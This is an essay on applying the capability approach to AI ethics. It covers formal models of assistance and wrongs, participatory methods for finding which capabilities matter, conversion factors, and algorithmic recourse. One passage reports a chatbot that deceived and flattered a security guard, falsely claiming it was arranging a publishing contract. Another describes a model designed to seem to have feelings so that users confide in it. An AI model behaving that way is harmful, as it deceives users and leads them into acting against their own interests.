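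Their AI example is a device that monitors an elderly parent who would rather have privacy, and reports to a son or daughter who values safety. The device removes one of the parent's best options, which is living unobserved. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) found that many healthy older adults reacted similarly, seeing the adoption of a support agent as giving up control. One of the study's storyboards showed an agent reporting a person's overspending to their spouse. Older adults who were already declining, and their caregivers, were willing to adopt an agent. The same product could therefore help one person and wrong another, and an assessor couldn't distinguish the two by age alone.

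*Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when an AI system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing. Under London and Heidari's test, a chatbot would almost never be justified in doing so, because it can nearly always give the user the missing information and let her decide. It is easier to justify software that she installs herself to block scam calls or stop her from sending messages when drunk.

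*Coercion* works by force or by a threat to worsen someone's options, when the person making the threat has no right to worsen them. As vacancies move online, a company that controls the main job site could demand sensitive personal data and lock out anyone who refuses. A jobseeker who could once apply for work and keep her medical history private would then have to give up one, and the life-plan condition fails if she cares about both. London and Heidari accept that some coercion is justified, as in a just prison. But a prison sentence removes most of the lives an inmate would choose, so the life-plan condition needs an exception that the formula doesn't contain.

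*Deception* means controlling what another person knows in order to steer her choice. Information is a resource, so hiding an option from her can remove it from Q. London and Heidari give the example of a language model whose design encourages users to think it has feelings, so that they confide in it and act on advice that is bad for them.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a harder case. A security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts wrote poems and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months, the chatbot praised the poems, claimed to be negotiating a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and told him where to meet an agent and sign, but nobody came. London and Heidari define deception as getting someone to do what the deceiver prefers, and nothing in Ji's account suggests that anyone wanted the guard to turn up. But the life-plan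 condition doesn't depend on intentions, so an assessor could still object if the episode took away options he valued.

*Exploitation* serves the material interests of the exploiter or a third party, whether or not it benefits the person exploited. London and Heidari mention social media companies that profit from users' attention even when the time online harms those users, and the poorly paid workers, often in low- and middle-income countries, who help develop AI systems.

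The workers' case shows a weakness in the model. Suppose a company offers a woman badly paid work labelling data, and she accepts because it is her best option. The offer adds a better option without removing any, so it meets the test for assistance with a life plan. London and Heidari reply that an unfair bargain violates the *minimum* condition, because Nussbaum's capability for affiliation includes being treated as an equal. But if one of her options cleared every threshold before the offer, it presumably still does, unless receiving an unfair offer lowers her standing whatever she chooses. If none did, the condition doesn't apply to her. It is more natural to say that the offer is both beneficial and unfair, and that the model accounts only for the benefit.

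*Domination* is the broadest of the five wrongs and includes exploitation and unjustified paternalism. The dominating party has enough power over someone's information or circumstances to get her to do what it wants, regardless of her own values. Its motive can be political rather than financial. For instance, someone who decides what a social media platform displays could spread misinformation to build support for a political movement.

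*Digital Domination* (2025) follows the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a stronger party dominates a weaker one whenever it *can* interfere in the weaker party's life at will and without accountability. A company that ran the only job site in a region would dominate jobseekers even if it treated them well. London and Heidari's definition also refers to power, but their conditions compare a person's options before and after an event, so they identify the wrong only when the company uses its power. To identify the wrong earlier, an assessor has to ask who could change the site's rules and who could prevent those changes.

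### Mistakes in the formulas

Some of London and Heidari's formulas don't match their explanations. The most serious mismatch concerns people who start below the minimum. London and Heidari write that the most significant benefits lift someone above a threshold she could not reach before. Her Q∗ was empty until then, because no option cleared every threshold. But the formula for assistance with real freedom requires a new option that is better than some option in the old Q∗. No option can meet this requirement when the old Q∗ is empty, so the people who gain most don't count as assisted.

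The same formula also works badly for people above the minimum. If an ordinary improvement in a basic capability counts as "better", someone passes the test even when nothing changes, as long as one of her existing options is better than another. If only crossing a threshold counts, nobody can pass, because everything in Q∗ has already crossed every threshold.

The formula for assistance with a life plan has a smaller flaw. London and Heidari explain that such assistance includes adding a new way to carry out a life plan without removing any others, but the formula can miss this. Suppose the agency keeps its recruiter, but the jobs in the next town involve a longer commute, so E scores 9 for work and 2 for home. E no longer beats B or C, and the formula shows no benefit, even though she has lost nothing and gained a chance at the most interesting work on the list.

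These problems are easy to fix. An assessor can count a change from an empty Q∗ to a non-empty one as a benefit. For people above the minimum, she can compare new options only with the best of the old ones. She can also count a new option as a benefit if no other option is better and the person keeps all their previous best options. Sets that each contain something valuable the other lacks are harder to compare, and rewording will not settle which is better.

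### Groups and fairness

The model describes one person at a time, and London and Heidari say it doesn't settle whose interests come first. They suggest extending it to products with many users by using a common or average life plan, but warn that a product might then assist many people who were already privileged.

Suppose 100 people use the agency, and 20 of them need to work during school hours. The tool assists the other 80 but fails the life-plan condition for these 20. Judged against an average life plan, it would probably look like a success. Read strictly, the life-plan condition would forbid the tool, even if it failed only one person. That is a very demanding standard for anything with thousands of users, but it forces the agency to look for a design that doesn't sacrifice anyone, such as keeping the recruiter.

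*CARE* (2026), a framework for assessing reproductive health technologies, also evaluates the effect on individual users, so that an overall figure doesn't hide the disadvantages of marginalised groups. An assessor can still sort the individual results by group, and would then see whether nearly all of the 20 were mothers.

Probabilities are a bigger problem than averages because an option is either in Q or not. A jobseeker with a one-in-five chance of a post and another with a one-in-fifty chance both count as having the option. If the tool's scoring halves the chances of everyone with a foreign accent, their lists of options may not change. A defender of the approach could treat a fair chance as a separate functioning, but would probably have to compare selection rates to check whether people have it.

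The life-plan condition also handles competition poorly. When two people want the same job and one gets it, the other loses an option that may have been among her best. Few people would say the employer has wronged her for that reason alone. To decide when such a loss is a wrong, the assessor needs a theory of who has a claim to what, which London and Heidari leave to future work.

### What the formalism is for

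London and Heidari say their precise conditions are not meant to be turned into software that certifies other software, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties with that use. One difficulty follows from their account of paternalism. A compliance program would need everyone's life goals as an input, and a developer who couldn't ask everyone would have to guess. London and Heidari say that acting on a wrong guess about what people value is one way paternalism becomes unjustified.

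They want the model to serve as a "common dictionary" for ethicists and engineers. Engineers are used to writing down exactly what a system should optimise, whereas ethicists tend to argue in prose, and the two groups can mean different things by "benefit". The mistakes in the formulas are some evidence that the notation helps, because nobody could have found them in a paper that only said AI should empower people. But the paper doesn't test whether developers who use the framework design something better. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the pair planned to study how developers take such considerations into account, and hoped to turn the framework into teaching material.

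Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, apply the approach without formulas. They note that London and Heidari use it to formalise ethical concerns, and say their own goals are different. They propose an audit in which ethicists or social scientists look for the conversion factors that developers have taken for granted. In one of their examples, a company uses AI to choose diabetes patients for a meal delivery programme, and its staff may wrongly assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave. An auditor can spot this mistake without writing down Q. The formal model is most useful when a system takes something away as well as providing something, because people describing a new product tend to list what it provides.

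*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) argues that the capability approach is hard for an AI agent to apply by itself, because the agent would need a deep understanding of what human situations mean and a list of fundamental capabilities, which is difficult to compile. It instead proposes measuring people's power by their ability to bring about any conditions they might want, which an agent could estimate mostly from how its environment works. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends this work and argues that an agent with such an objective would have reason to follow orders, avoid irreversible changes and share resources fairly.

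The complaint is partly misplaced, since London and Heidari never meant their model to be an agent's objective. They also wanted to let the jobseeker decide what matters more to her, and the alternative gives that up. If every possible goal counts, practising interviews and working school hours both add to her power, and the weights in the measure determine which matters more.

Ji makes the deeper objection that assistance presupposes a goal or a life plan, but people face some of their biggest decisions before they have one. A student might choose computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while the same technology is changing the entry-level jobs she hopes for. She is still working out what kind of life she wants, and software that ranks careers or estimates her chances may shape her answer. Ji thinks such systems can give people the appearance of a momentous choice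 while weakening their ability to make one.

London and Heidari partly answer Ji's objection, because they include the freedom to form and revise a life plan among the things the basic minimum protects. But their formulas hold v fixed, and they leave changes in a person's values to later work. If a career adviser chatbot leaves all the student's options open but persuades her to stop caring about most of them, a comparison shows no loss whether it uses her old values or her new ones. The objection has little force against a tool that plans meals or blocks scam calls, where people mostly know what they want. For career advice, and for chatbots that people confide in for months, an assessor should also record what users wanted before they started and ask them later how they came to change their minds.

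## Asking affected people which capabilities matter

What people tell an assessor they want depends on how she asks. The employment agency in the last example needed to know that some jobseekers can work only during school hours. If it had asked whether they would like to record interviews at any time of day, most would probably have said yes, and school might never have come up.

*Capability elicitation* is a structured process in which affected people say which capabilities a project should protect or expand. In ordinary user research, a company often decides what to build before asking people how they would like it to work.

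### Six steps

The published proposals cover different parts of the process. Together they suggest six steps:

1. Identify everyone whose capability set the project could change.
2. Recruit people from each of these groups.
3. Ask them about their lives before describing the technology.
4. Turn their answers into capability statements.
5. Take the statements back to the participants and correct them.
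6. Decide with the participants whether to build the system at all.

At the agency, the affected people include everyone on its books, the recruiter whose job the tool would replace, and people who gave up on the agency years ago. A group that nobody thinks of at the start can be overlooked for a long time. Bondi and colleagues give the example of crash-test dummies, which engineers modelled on the average man. Cars that looked safe in the tests left women 47 per cent more likely than men to be seriously injured in a crash.

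An interviewer can learn about a jobseeker's life by asking when she last turned down work, and why. Bondi and colleagues suggest similar questions, such as "What do you do currently? What would support your work?" The answers then need translating, because people tend to talk about events and things, and a capability is neither. Some invented answers show the difference:

| What a jobseeker says | As a feature or resource | As a capability |
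|---|---|---|
| "I turned down the bookkeeping job because I pick my son up at three." | A filter for part-time jobs | Being able to hold a bookkeeping job and look after her son |
| "The recruiter rang them and told them I was good." | A human recruiter | Being able to get an employer to consider her without recent office experience |
| "I don't want my boss to find out I'm looking." | Privacy settings | Being able to look for work without risking the job she has |

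A capability statement describes what a person should be able to do or be, without specifying how to bring it about. Suppose an employment agency wants employers to consider a job seeker. A recruiter could phone them, but trial shifts might work too. If the agency writes down "a human recruiter" as the capability, it has chosen a solution before looking for others.

The translation can go wrong, so the interviewer has to show it to the jobseeker. She may reply that her mother can collect the boy, and that the difficulty is working past six, when her mother leaves for a night shift. Jobs that end at five would then suit her, although they don't fit school hours.

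The last step is the easiest to leave out. Lundgard recognizes that participants may conclude that nobody should build or deploy a system, because it would damage people's capabilities across society even if it worked well for its users. An agency can't offer that choice after signing a contract for the tool, so the interviews have to come before the contract.

### What PACT adds

PACT covers most of these steps. Bondi and colleagues begin with three routes by which an AI project can affect what people are able to do:

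- It can give them a resource, such as software that answers a blind person's questions about her surroundings.
- It can help them develop skills or other personal characteristics.
- It can change their material and social environment, as predictive policing does when it sends more officers to a neighbourhood.

The routes help identify the affected people, because a change in the environment affects people who never use the software. Only police officers use the software, but residents of the neighbourhood may be safer from armed robbery. If the police already treat some residents worse than others, those treated worse may also lose some of their freedom to move around.

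For choosing what to aim at, PACT has four sets of questions, which run roughly as follows:

1. Which functionings do members of each group wish they could achieve through the project?
2. Which functionings are the priority for the most vulnerable people, and do other groups share that priority?
3. Are any of the capability sets "fertile", meaning that they would secure other capabilities?
4. How closely do the project's values match the community's, and can the project respond to the needs people express?

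Bondi and colleagues use "capability sets" loosely here to mean the capabilities a project should pursue. They keep the questions open-ended because they fear a checklist would give "a cheap seal of approval" to projects that nobody had examined properly.

The wording of the first question is unfortunate, because asking what people could achieve *through the project* assumes the project will go ahead and invites them to fit their needs to it. Elsewhere, Bondi and colleagues argue for settling on capabilities before turning to established tools, and for letting communities decide whether to use AI at all. In discussing the fourth question, they recognize that a community may find it acceptable to hunt elephants while the designers want to stop poaching, or may have no interest in AI. They recommend consulting people early, so that such a conflict can stop a project before anyone has invested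 much in it.

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit introduced the idea of a *fertile functioning*, one that tends to secure others once a person has it. Reading can help someone find work, keep in touch with friends and deal with officials. Bondi and colleagues also mention online piecework, which could give disabled people flexible jobs without a commute if companies design it thoughtfully. They suggest that having a say in the project could be fertile too, since people who decide which capabilities to pursue may gain more control over other parts of their lives.

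Fertility, the extent to which one capability leads to others, is a sensible way to set priorities when a project can't do everything. But it depends on local conditions, since learning to read does little for a person's job prospects where there are no jobs. Ranking by fertility would also probably put play last, although play is on Nussbaum's list because people value it for its own sake. Fertility therefore works better for choosing between capabilities that participants value about equally than for overruling their priorities.

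PACT also sets terms for the partnership. Researchers should make every effort to find at least one member of each affected group to serve as a partner or on an advisory panel consulted throughout the project. They should compensate participants for their time, "whether monetarily or otherwise", and credit anyone who significantly influenced the work, as a co-author or in some other way. Both sides should agree at the start on how long the project will last and how it could end. Community representatives, like the researchers, must have the power to end it. The researchers should also agree among themselves on what would make them stop, such as finding that the problem needs expertise they lack.

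The phrase "or otherwise" leaves a large loophole, because co-authorship, which academics value highly, is worth very little to a cleaner who has missed a shift. The power to end a project is more valuable, but Bondi and colleagues don't say who would keep the data and software afterwards.

For conversations with affected people, Bondi and colleagues borrow methods from participatory design, in which future users help design a system. Researchers can give people a diary and a camera to record their surroundings, ask a group to imagine a perfect solution, or have participants act out a proposal. In community-based system dynamics, community members draw diagrams of causes and feedback loops. When groups disagree, Bondi and colleagues prefer moderated discussion to a simple vote.

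### The tuberculosis workshops in Mumbai

Some of PACT's authors had helped run two workshops in Mumbai called "AI vs. tuberculosis". Local collaborators who specialise in connecting Indian health organisations found the participants. These included medical and other experts, non-profit organisations, state and local health officials, people from industry, and researchers. According to Bondi and colleagues, the participants quickly identified the areas of greatest need in tuberculosis care, many of which AI researchers would not have thought of. People who rarely talked to each other also came up with initial ideas for solutions.

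Bondi and colleagues don't mention any patients. Health workers can say when people abandon treatment, but a patient may have reasons she has never told a clinic, such as hiding her illness from an employer. The workshops came before any particular project, so starting with organisations may have been reasonable. The workshops are evidence that talking to health professionals improves on what AI researchers would come up with alone, but they don't show what happens when affected people choose the capabilities.

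Bondi and colleagues argue for PACT as a way of working, but they did not take a project through it from beginning to end or compare its results with those of ordinary consultation. They are confident that methods for measuring capabilities exist, but they do not endorse one. They give good reasons to expect that researchers who ask affected people will hear about needs they would otherwise have missed, but no evidence on whether those researchers then build better systems.

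### From answers to a standard

Lundgard goes further towards measurement. He adapts a process in five steps from Colleen Murphy and Paolo Gardoni:

1. Work with the affected people to select the relevant capabilities.
2. Choose indicators for each capability, which can be numbers, ratings or written testimony.
3. Convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1. (This step is optional.)
4. Combine the results, for example by averaging them.
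5. Redesign and re-evaluate the system until everyone reaches a baseline level, and then raise the baseline.

Lundgard imagines how this might go for the job sites and predictive text from earlier in his paper. Jobseekers, including some who use screen readers, might choose the ability to complete an application test, measured by whether they submit it without reporting difficulties. They might also want to be able to reach a human hiring agent. Speakers of African-American English might ask for an enjoyable experience and some control over the predictions. These are Lundgard's guesses, because he didn't run the process with anyone.

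Even among the guesses, an indicator can easily measure something other than its capability. Lundgard would check whether jobseekers can reach a human by looking for customer support on the site. But customer support is a resource, and a jobseeker who can't use a phone may get nothing from a helpline.

Averaging can also hide a serious shortfall in one capability. Suppose a blind jobseeker scores 1 for using the site with ease, 0.9 for reaching a human and 0.2 for completing the test. Her average is 0.7, which clears a baseline of 0.6, although she can't complete the test she came to take. Lundgard doesn't say clearly whether the baseline applies to the average or to each capability. It should apply to each, since he agrees with Nussbaum that no single scale can measure all capabilities.

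Lundgard calls the result a principle of "equal capabilities", but strictly it sets minimum levels. Raising the minimum helps whoever is lowest, although two people can both meet it and still be far apart. Participants would need to understand this, since they might accept a minimum for some capabilities, such as an enjoyable experience, and insist on equality for others, such as the chance to complete the test.

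### Consulting designers and clinicians

Some capability methods rely more on Nussbaum's list and on professionals. In her doctoral dissertation, the philosopher Naomi Jacobs developed *capability sensitive design*, which combines Nussbaum's theory with value sensitive design. In that older method, designers identify the people a technology affects and build it around values such as privacy and autonomy. Designers who only collect values can't tell which ones deserve support. Nussbaum's theory gives them a standard for judging those values and draws their attention to differences between people and to existing injustices.

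Jacobs demonstrated the method on a hypothetical therapy chatbot. She also interviewed nine design experts about the method's strengths and weaknesses and whether they could use it in practice, according to TU Eindhoven's *How 'ethics by design' could remedy the concerns arising from behavior change technologies*. Designers are well placed to assess the method, but they can't stand in for the people who would use the chatbot. *Creating Digital Health Technology for Gender Equity* applies the same approach to health technology and argues that attention to conversion factors can help designers build products that serve people equally.

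ARTIS is an AI interface for children who have difficulty understanding what they read. In *A Participatory Strategy for AI Ethics in Education and Rehabilitation*, Cesaroni, Pasqua and colleagues (2025) describe how its team combined the capability approach with value sensitive design. They divide development into three phases: building a proof of concept, refining it through interviews and focus groups, and evaluating it in real settings. ARTIS had reached the second phase when they wrote the paper.

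Twelve people took part in that phase. Six were developers and engineers, who assessed, among other things, the quality of the data and whether the words and pictograms were suitable. The other six were clinicians from a research and care centre in Rome. Much of the discussion with the clinicians was about control. If the software did too much by itself, the adult could no longer direct the session, but if it needed constant adjustment, the clinician would spend the session managing it instead of helping the child. The two groups also had to reconcile their ideas of how the interface should work. The team then built a second prototype to combine the technical and therapeutic requirements better.

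The consultation affected the product, but Cesaroni and colleagues don't list the individual changes, so readers can't trace a feature back to a clinician's comment. They say that developers should involve children, families and teachers, but report none among the participants. The clinicians' main concern was a plausible one for clinicians, but a child might have cared more about whether other children would see her using the software, or whether she could read a comic with it. Interviewing children with reading difficulties takes skill, but a team that already uses pictograms to help them understand a text could also use pictograms to ask them questions.

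### Who turns up

ARTIS is typical in recruiting the people who were easiest to reach. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 37 AI projects found their participants and interviewed five researchers about their own attempts to do so. (Elizabeth Bondi-Kelly, a co-author, had earlier worked on PACT.) The projects tended to recruit people who would use the system or who labelled its data. In health care, doctors or nurses often use risk scores to make decisions that patients have to live with. Some projects left groups out because those groups were hard to engage and had only an indirect relationship to the system. For example, a project building a tool for health workers left out patients.

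Researchers usually started recruitment themselves, most often through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups. This saves time, because a charity already has the trust of people who may have good reason to distrust a university. But it also gives the charity a lot of influence over who speaks, and is likely to miss people who belong to no organisation. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. Cold calls had mixed results, and one interviewee described a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting any collaborations.

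Money and time explain much of this. One interviewee said that funding for work with community organisations is harder to find than funding for defence and security. Another had left out a group because ethical approval and other obstacles could have added years to the study. This interviewee regretted the decision and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Published papers seldom mention such decisions. Kim and colleagues found many papers too vague to classify, and learned about failed attempts only from the interviews. They recommend that researchers record refusals and unanswered invitations as well as successes.

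The review has the same limitation as the work it covers. Kim and colleagues contacted ten researchers they already knew of and interviewed the five who agreed. They interviewed no community groups, and a charity might explain why it ignored an email very differently than a researcher would.

*When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) is a rare account of failed recruitment. Munarini ran workshops on fairness in automated hiring, including one for people aged roughly 18 to 35 who weren't AI experts and identified with a group that might face discrimination. Ten people registered, but only one was there at the start. Three more arrived within forty minutes, but two of them hadn't registered, so it seems only two of the ten who registered came.

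The workshop had no money to pay participants. To make it easier for people worried about surveillance to take part, Munarini also did not collect names or email addresses, and therefore couldn't send a reminder. Following PACT's advice on compensation and regular contact would avoid these problems, but paying people and staying in touch usually requires knowing who they are. Munarini's other workshops, which were part of larger events, drew 14 and 11 people.

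Munarini had four participants and replaced the planned group exercises with a single conversation, in which they talked at length about their own experiences. One later helped run the next workshop. Munarini concludes that the diversity of participants matters more than their number. This is reasonable for discovering needs, since one blind jobseeker is enough to reveal that a test doesn't work with her screen reader. But four people can't show how common a problem is, or speak for the groups they come from. People who spend an unpaid afternoon discussing AI and equity are also likely to be unusually interested in the subject.

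### Four ways to ask

Even with the right people in the room, the kind of question determines what they can say. Suppose that a market trader is applying for a loan, and that a lender's software will assess her. She might give four quite different answers (all invented):

| Question | A possible answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open: "What would you like to be able to do that you can't do now?" | "Keep the stall open through the rainy season." | Anything she takes for granted or doesn't know about |
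| From Nussbaum's list: "Do you get time to play, or to see friends?" | "Not since I took on the last loan." | Needs that the list's headings don't bring to mind |
| Preference: "Would you rather have a larger loan or a lower interest rate?" | "A lower rate." | Whether either loan would keep the stall open |
| Fairness: "How should the software treat people fairly?" | "It shouldn't mark me down for having three children." | What happens to her once she has the loan |

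The main advantage of an open question is that it can bring up things the interviewer hadn't thought of, such as the rainy season. Bondi and colleagues favour this approach, and want communities to choose the capabilities by consensus. But the trader can't raise a problem she hasn't noticed. If the software refuses her without giving a reason, she may blame bad luck. Lundgard uses Nussbaum's list to identify two harms here. A person who doesn't know why she was refused will find it harder to plan her next application, which affects her capability for practical reason. If she can't challenge the refusal, she also loses some control over her environment.

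Showing people a list of capabilities can bring up things that an open interview would miss, but it also suggests answers. People may agree that play matters because someone asked about it, or try to fit a complaint about a landlord under the heading "bodily health". Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking the open question first, showing the list afterwards, and recording which capabilities came up at each stage.

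Asking people for their preferences is useful when the options are fixed and the same decision keeps coming up. Bondi and colleagues describe a food charity for which Anson Kahng and colleagues collected people's preferences about which food pantry should receive a donation. Kahng's team then built a simulated voter for each person, so that the charity didn't have to consult everyone about every delivery. Interviews about capabilities could not settle hundreds of such choices, but they can reveal that all the available options are bad. If every pantry closed before people finished work, for example, asking people to compare pantries would not reveal the problem.

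The most thorough trial of consulting affected people concerned fairness. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to assess software that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks from 20 features, such as savings, age and job. Each session lasted about 95 minutes. Researchers explained the features and how the model worked, asked participants what fairness meant to them, and then showed them eight existing fairness measures as examples. Participants used an interactive tool, with some help, to turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check.

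The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied a single existing measure, 8 combined several, and 6 were new measures of outcomes. The other 18 were about procedure: which features the model should use and how much weight it should give them. One participant wanted the software to ignore gender, foreign worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Another wanted unskilled workers who would repay to have the same chance of a good rating as others who would repay. Only 2 of the 15 criteria that used a single measure were about age or gender, and the rest concerned features that the law doesn't usually protect.

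These results are good evidence that people without training can state precise criteria, and that experts who check only age and gender overlook things that applicants care about. The results also include objections that questions about capabilities would tend to miss. Someone who objects to the use of her telephone in a loan decision is objecting to how the lender decides, whatever the loan would do for her. Lenders should hear such objections, but following them literally may not help, because a model that ignores gender can still treat women worse if other features are closely related to gender.

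Participants had already studied the model's features when the researchers asked what fairness meant to them, and most built their ideas around those features. Some, for example, wanted to protect applicants with more than two dependants. An interviewer interested in capabilities would have asked what those applicants' income had to cover and whether a loan would leave them better off. Nobody asked these questions, so none of the 47 criteria could identify a lender that treated all applicants equally but drove them into debt.

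The study also had only 18 participants, recruited through a university's public postings and social media. Twelve of them had already had a loan approved. People whom lenders have repeatedly refused might have produced a different list.

It makes sense for a lender to ask about capabilities first, to find out whether and how a loan would help, and then to ask about fairness once there is a specific procedure to examine. If the lender starts with fairness, participants may spend an hour and a half improving a system they would rather not have.

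### When people ask for too little

Adaptive preferences can distort the results of all of these methods, and Lundgard lists them among the limitations of his own process. A woman who has cleaned offices for ten years may ask the agency only for steadier cleaning shifts. If the agency records this as the capability that matters, it will judge the interview tool by her low expectations, and the tool may pass easily.

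Bondi and colleagues repeat Sen's objection to utility, that deprivation can lead people to want less, but then ask communities to choose the capabilities. Their guiding questions include no way to check whether deprivation has shaped the choice.

Adaptation probably distorts the cleaner's judgement of what matters more than her account of what she can do. She may be content and still report accurately that she can't get an interview for a bookkeeping job, although she may also have stopped noticing which jobs exist. An interviewer should therefore ask both what matters to people and what they can do, and look closely at anything they say they can't do but don't mention as a priority.

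A modest request may also have other explanations. The cleaner may want more but ask only for what she thinks the agency can provide. Or she may have considered office work and decided she dislikes it. The interviewer can ask what she would want if the hours and pay were the same, or what she would want for her son. Her answers won't prove which explanation is right, but they are better evidence than the interviewer's own opinion about cleaning.

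One reply to the objection is that deliberation may change adaptive preferences. If the cleaner talks to someone who moved from cleaning to bookkeeping at forty, she may reconsider what is possible for her. Whether this works depends on who takes part, since people who share the same deprivation may only confirm each other's expectations, and someone with more status may talk them out of asking for anything. The reply is also untested in this literature, and neither Bondi and colleagues nor Lundgard reports evidence that deliberation changes adaptive preferences.

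The other reply is to set a minimum list of capabilities that applies whatever people ask for. Nussbaum's ten capabilities can serve as that list. Elizabeth Anderson, as Lundgard explains, instead proposes whatever people need to function as equal citizens in a democracy. Under either standard, the agency would have to make its test work with a screen reader, even if every blind jobseeker had given up hope of completing such a test.

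Both replies can become paternalistic. A theorist who believes that deprivation has distorted people's values can dismiss any answer she dislikes, and the poorer the participants are, the easier it is to dismiss them. Facilitators can also steer a discussion. Munarini opened the workshops with a ten-minute presentation on the hype around AI, the habit of treating social problems as technical ones, and biased algorithms. The presentation also introduced "Question Zero", whether AI is necessary in a given setting at all, and gave a positive example of a chatbot that a South African organisation had designed with participants. Some introduction was necessary, because people can't judge a hiring system they know nothing about, but it is hard to tell afterwards which concerns the participants already had.

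A minimum list does less damage if project teams use it only to add capabilities. An accessible test does not wrong a blind person who prefers cleaning, since she doesn't have to take it. The team should not use the list to remove something people asked for on the grounds that they should want something better.

Limited budgets make this harder. To pay for an appeals process that nobody requested, the agency may have to give up the recruiter everybody wants to keep. It should explain why it thinks appeals matter and let the jobseekers choose, unless their choice would push somebody else below the minimum. It can also publish a list of the capabilities people asked for and a list of those it added on their behalf, with a reason for each addition, so that jobseekers can object to any addition they think is a waste of money.

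## Finding what keeps people from using what a system offers

A project team can agree with people on which capabilities matter and build what they asked for, yet some of them may still be unable to use it. A patient may have no freezer for the meals a health service sends her, or a father may have no one to look after his children during the extra shifts a lender advises him to work. Developers rarely record these conversion factors, because most of them lie outside the software.

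### What designers assume

Ratti and Graves start from what Nussbaum calls a *combined capability*, which depends on a person's own abilities and her political, social and economic surroundings. A policy-maker has to take these conditions into account, though an analyst can consider a capability apart from them. For example, a law that keeps children in school until they are eighteen may do little for girls in a neighbourhood that disapproves of educating them.

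They propose that an AI tool raises an ethical issue, even if it complies with the law, when it has a negative effect on one of Nussbaum's central capabilities. They admit that this sounds no easier to apply than a principle such as "respect autonomy", because a developer can't tell from it which designs have such an effect. To make it usable, they ask which conversion factors the developers assume people must have to benefit, and then how the data and the design take account of those factors. The first question takes philosophy and social research to answer, and the second takes technical work.

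Their main real-world example is an American health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. The software used past spending on health care as a stand-in for need. It looked well calibrated across races, but it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending reflects illness only among people who can get care, and access depends on things like insurance, a stable income and a nearby clinic. If a hospital gives extra help to the patients with the highest scores, a sick person with poor access to care can lose her place to a healthier person with good access.

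A statistician could find this error by comparing the scores with how ill people were, but she would need a reason to distrust the spending data, and asking Ratti and Graves's question would give her one.

Their definition of an ethical issue is less satisfactory. They tend to say that a tool restricts the capabilities of anyone it fails to help. This is fair in the hospital example, because patients compete for the same help. But a diabetic who can't store free frozen meals is no worse off than before, unless the meals replaced something she relied on. What the developers owe her depends partly on whether they made her worse off or only failed to help her.

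### Tracing the factors in one deployment

Conversion factors matter both when a system selects people and when those people try to use what they receive. To find these factors, an assessor can follow one person from the first record about her to the benefit she is supposed to get, and identify the assumptions built into each stage.

The table does this for Ratti and Graves's diabetes meal programme. The blood tests, kitchen equipment and journey to the clinic are their examples, and the other rows are additions.

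| Kind of factor | What the programme assumes | Evidence that would show otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Patients can test their blood sugar and understand the reading | Watch some patients take a test, and ask what they would do next |
| Personal | Patients can open and heat the meals | Try the packaging with people who have poor sight or weak hands |
| Social | The patient can eat differently from her family | Ask who cooks, who eats, and whether the meals get shared |
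| Social | Patients don't mind if neighbours learn of the illness | Interview people who declined, and see whether more accept a plain box |
| Environmental | Homes have a freezer and a microwave | Ask everyone at enrolment, and visit some people in temporary housing |
| Environmental | Couriers can reach the address | Compare failed deliveries by district |
| Environmental | Patients can travel to a clinic, so their records are complete | Compare gaps in the records with distance and bus routes |

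The company already has some of this evidence, such as the courier's log. The log shows where deliveries fail but not why, so somebody still has to ask. It also omits patients the software never selected, so the company has to look for them through clinics, hostels or community groups.

Gaps in the records need particular care. A patient's missing blood sugar results may mean that she had no transport to the clinic, that she ignored medical advice, or that she monitors herself carefully at home with her own device. An analyst who fills every gap with an average treats these patients as if they were alike. Leaving out incomplete records is also risky, because scanned records often contain gaps and mistakes and may come disproportionately from underserved areas. Ratti and Graves quote the developers of MEDomics, a system for organising health data, who selected people with the fullest and most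 continuous records for further modelling.

The audit that Ratti and Graves propose has four steps, all inside the company:

1. The developers document how they built the tool, from defining the problem to checking the results.
2. Software searches the documents for passages that bear on conversion factors, using terms chosen by the auditor and other experts.
3. The auditors compare these passages with research on what people need in order to benefit.
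4. The auditors and developers meet to discuss changes to the design.

The search is the audit's weak point because the software can only find what the developers wrote down. If they never considered that some patients lack a freezer, their documents won't mention it. The auditors may notice the omission, but patients would notice it sooner, and none of the four steps requires anyone to talk to patients. Ratti and Graves call the final meeting participatory, although the participants they describe are auditors and developers. They also illustrate the audit with an imagined company, so they have yet to show that it works on a real product. Interviewing patients before the third step would probably improve the audit more than better search software would.

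### Advice that a rejected applicant can follow

When software rejects a loan application, the lender can tell the applicant what to change to be approved. Computer scientists call this *algorithmic recourse*. It grew out of counterfactual explanation, in which researchers find and report a small change to the applicant's details that reverses the software's decision. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2018 that reporting this change could explain the decision, give the applicant grounds to contest it and show her how to reverse it.

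In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) reply that explaining a decision and advising someone about it are separate tasks. "If you were younger, we would have approved the loan" may be a true explanation, but nobody can act on it. "Pay off some of your debt" may be good advice even when the applicant's age counted most against her. A lender who then gives only the advice conceals the main reason for the refusal, and may also conceal discrimination, so applicants need both the explanation and the advice.

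Sullivan and Verreault-Julien treat recourse as a recommendation, closer to what film and news services do when they pick a few items from a very long list. They use the capability approach to say what makes a recommendation good:

- The advice must fall within the person's capability set. If she can't follow it, she doesn't have recourse.
- The lender should judge advice by the freedom it gives her, even if she decides not to follow it.
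- She should get several recommendations that differ in how long they take and what resources they need.
- Among recommendations people can follow, those that do more for their other capabilities are better.
- The lender should hesitate to withhold advice because it looks too difficult, since it seldom knows enough about her to judge.

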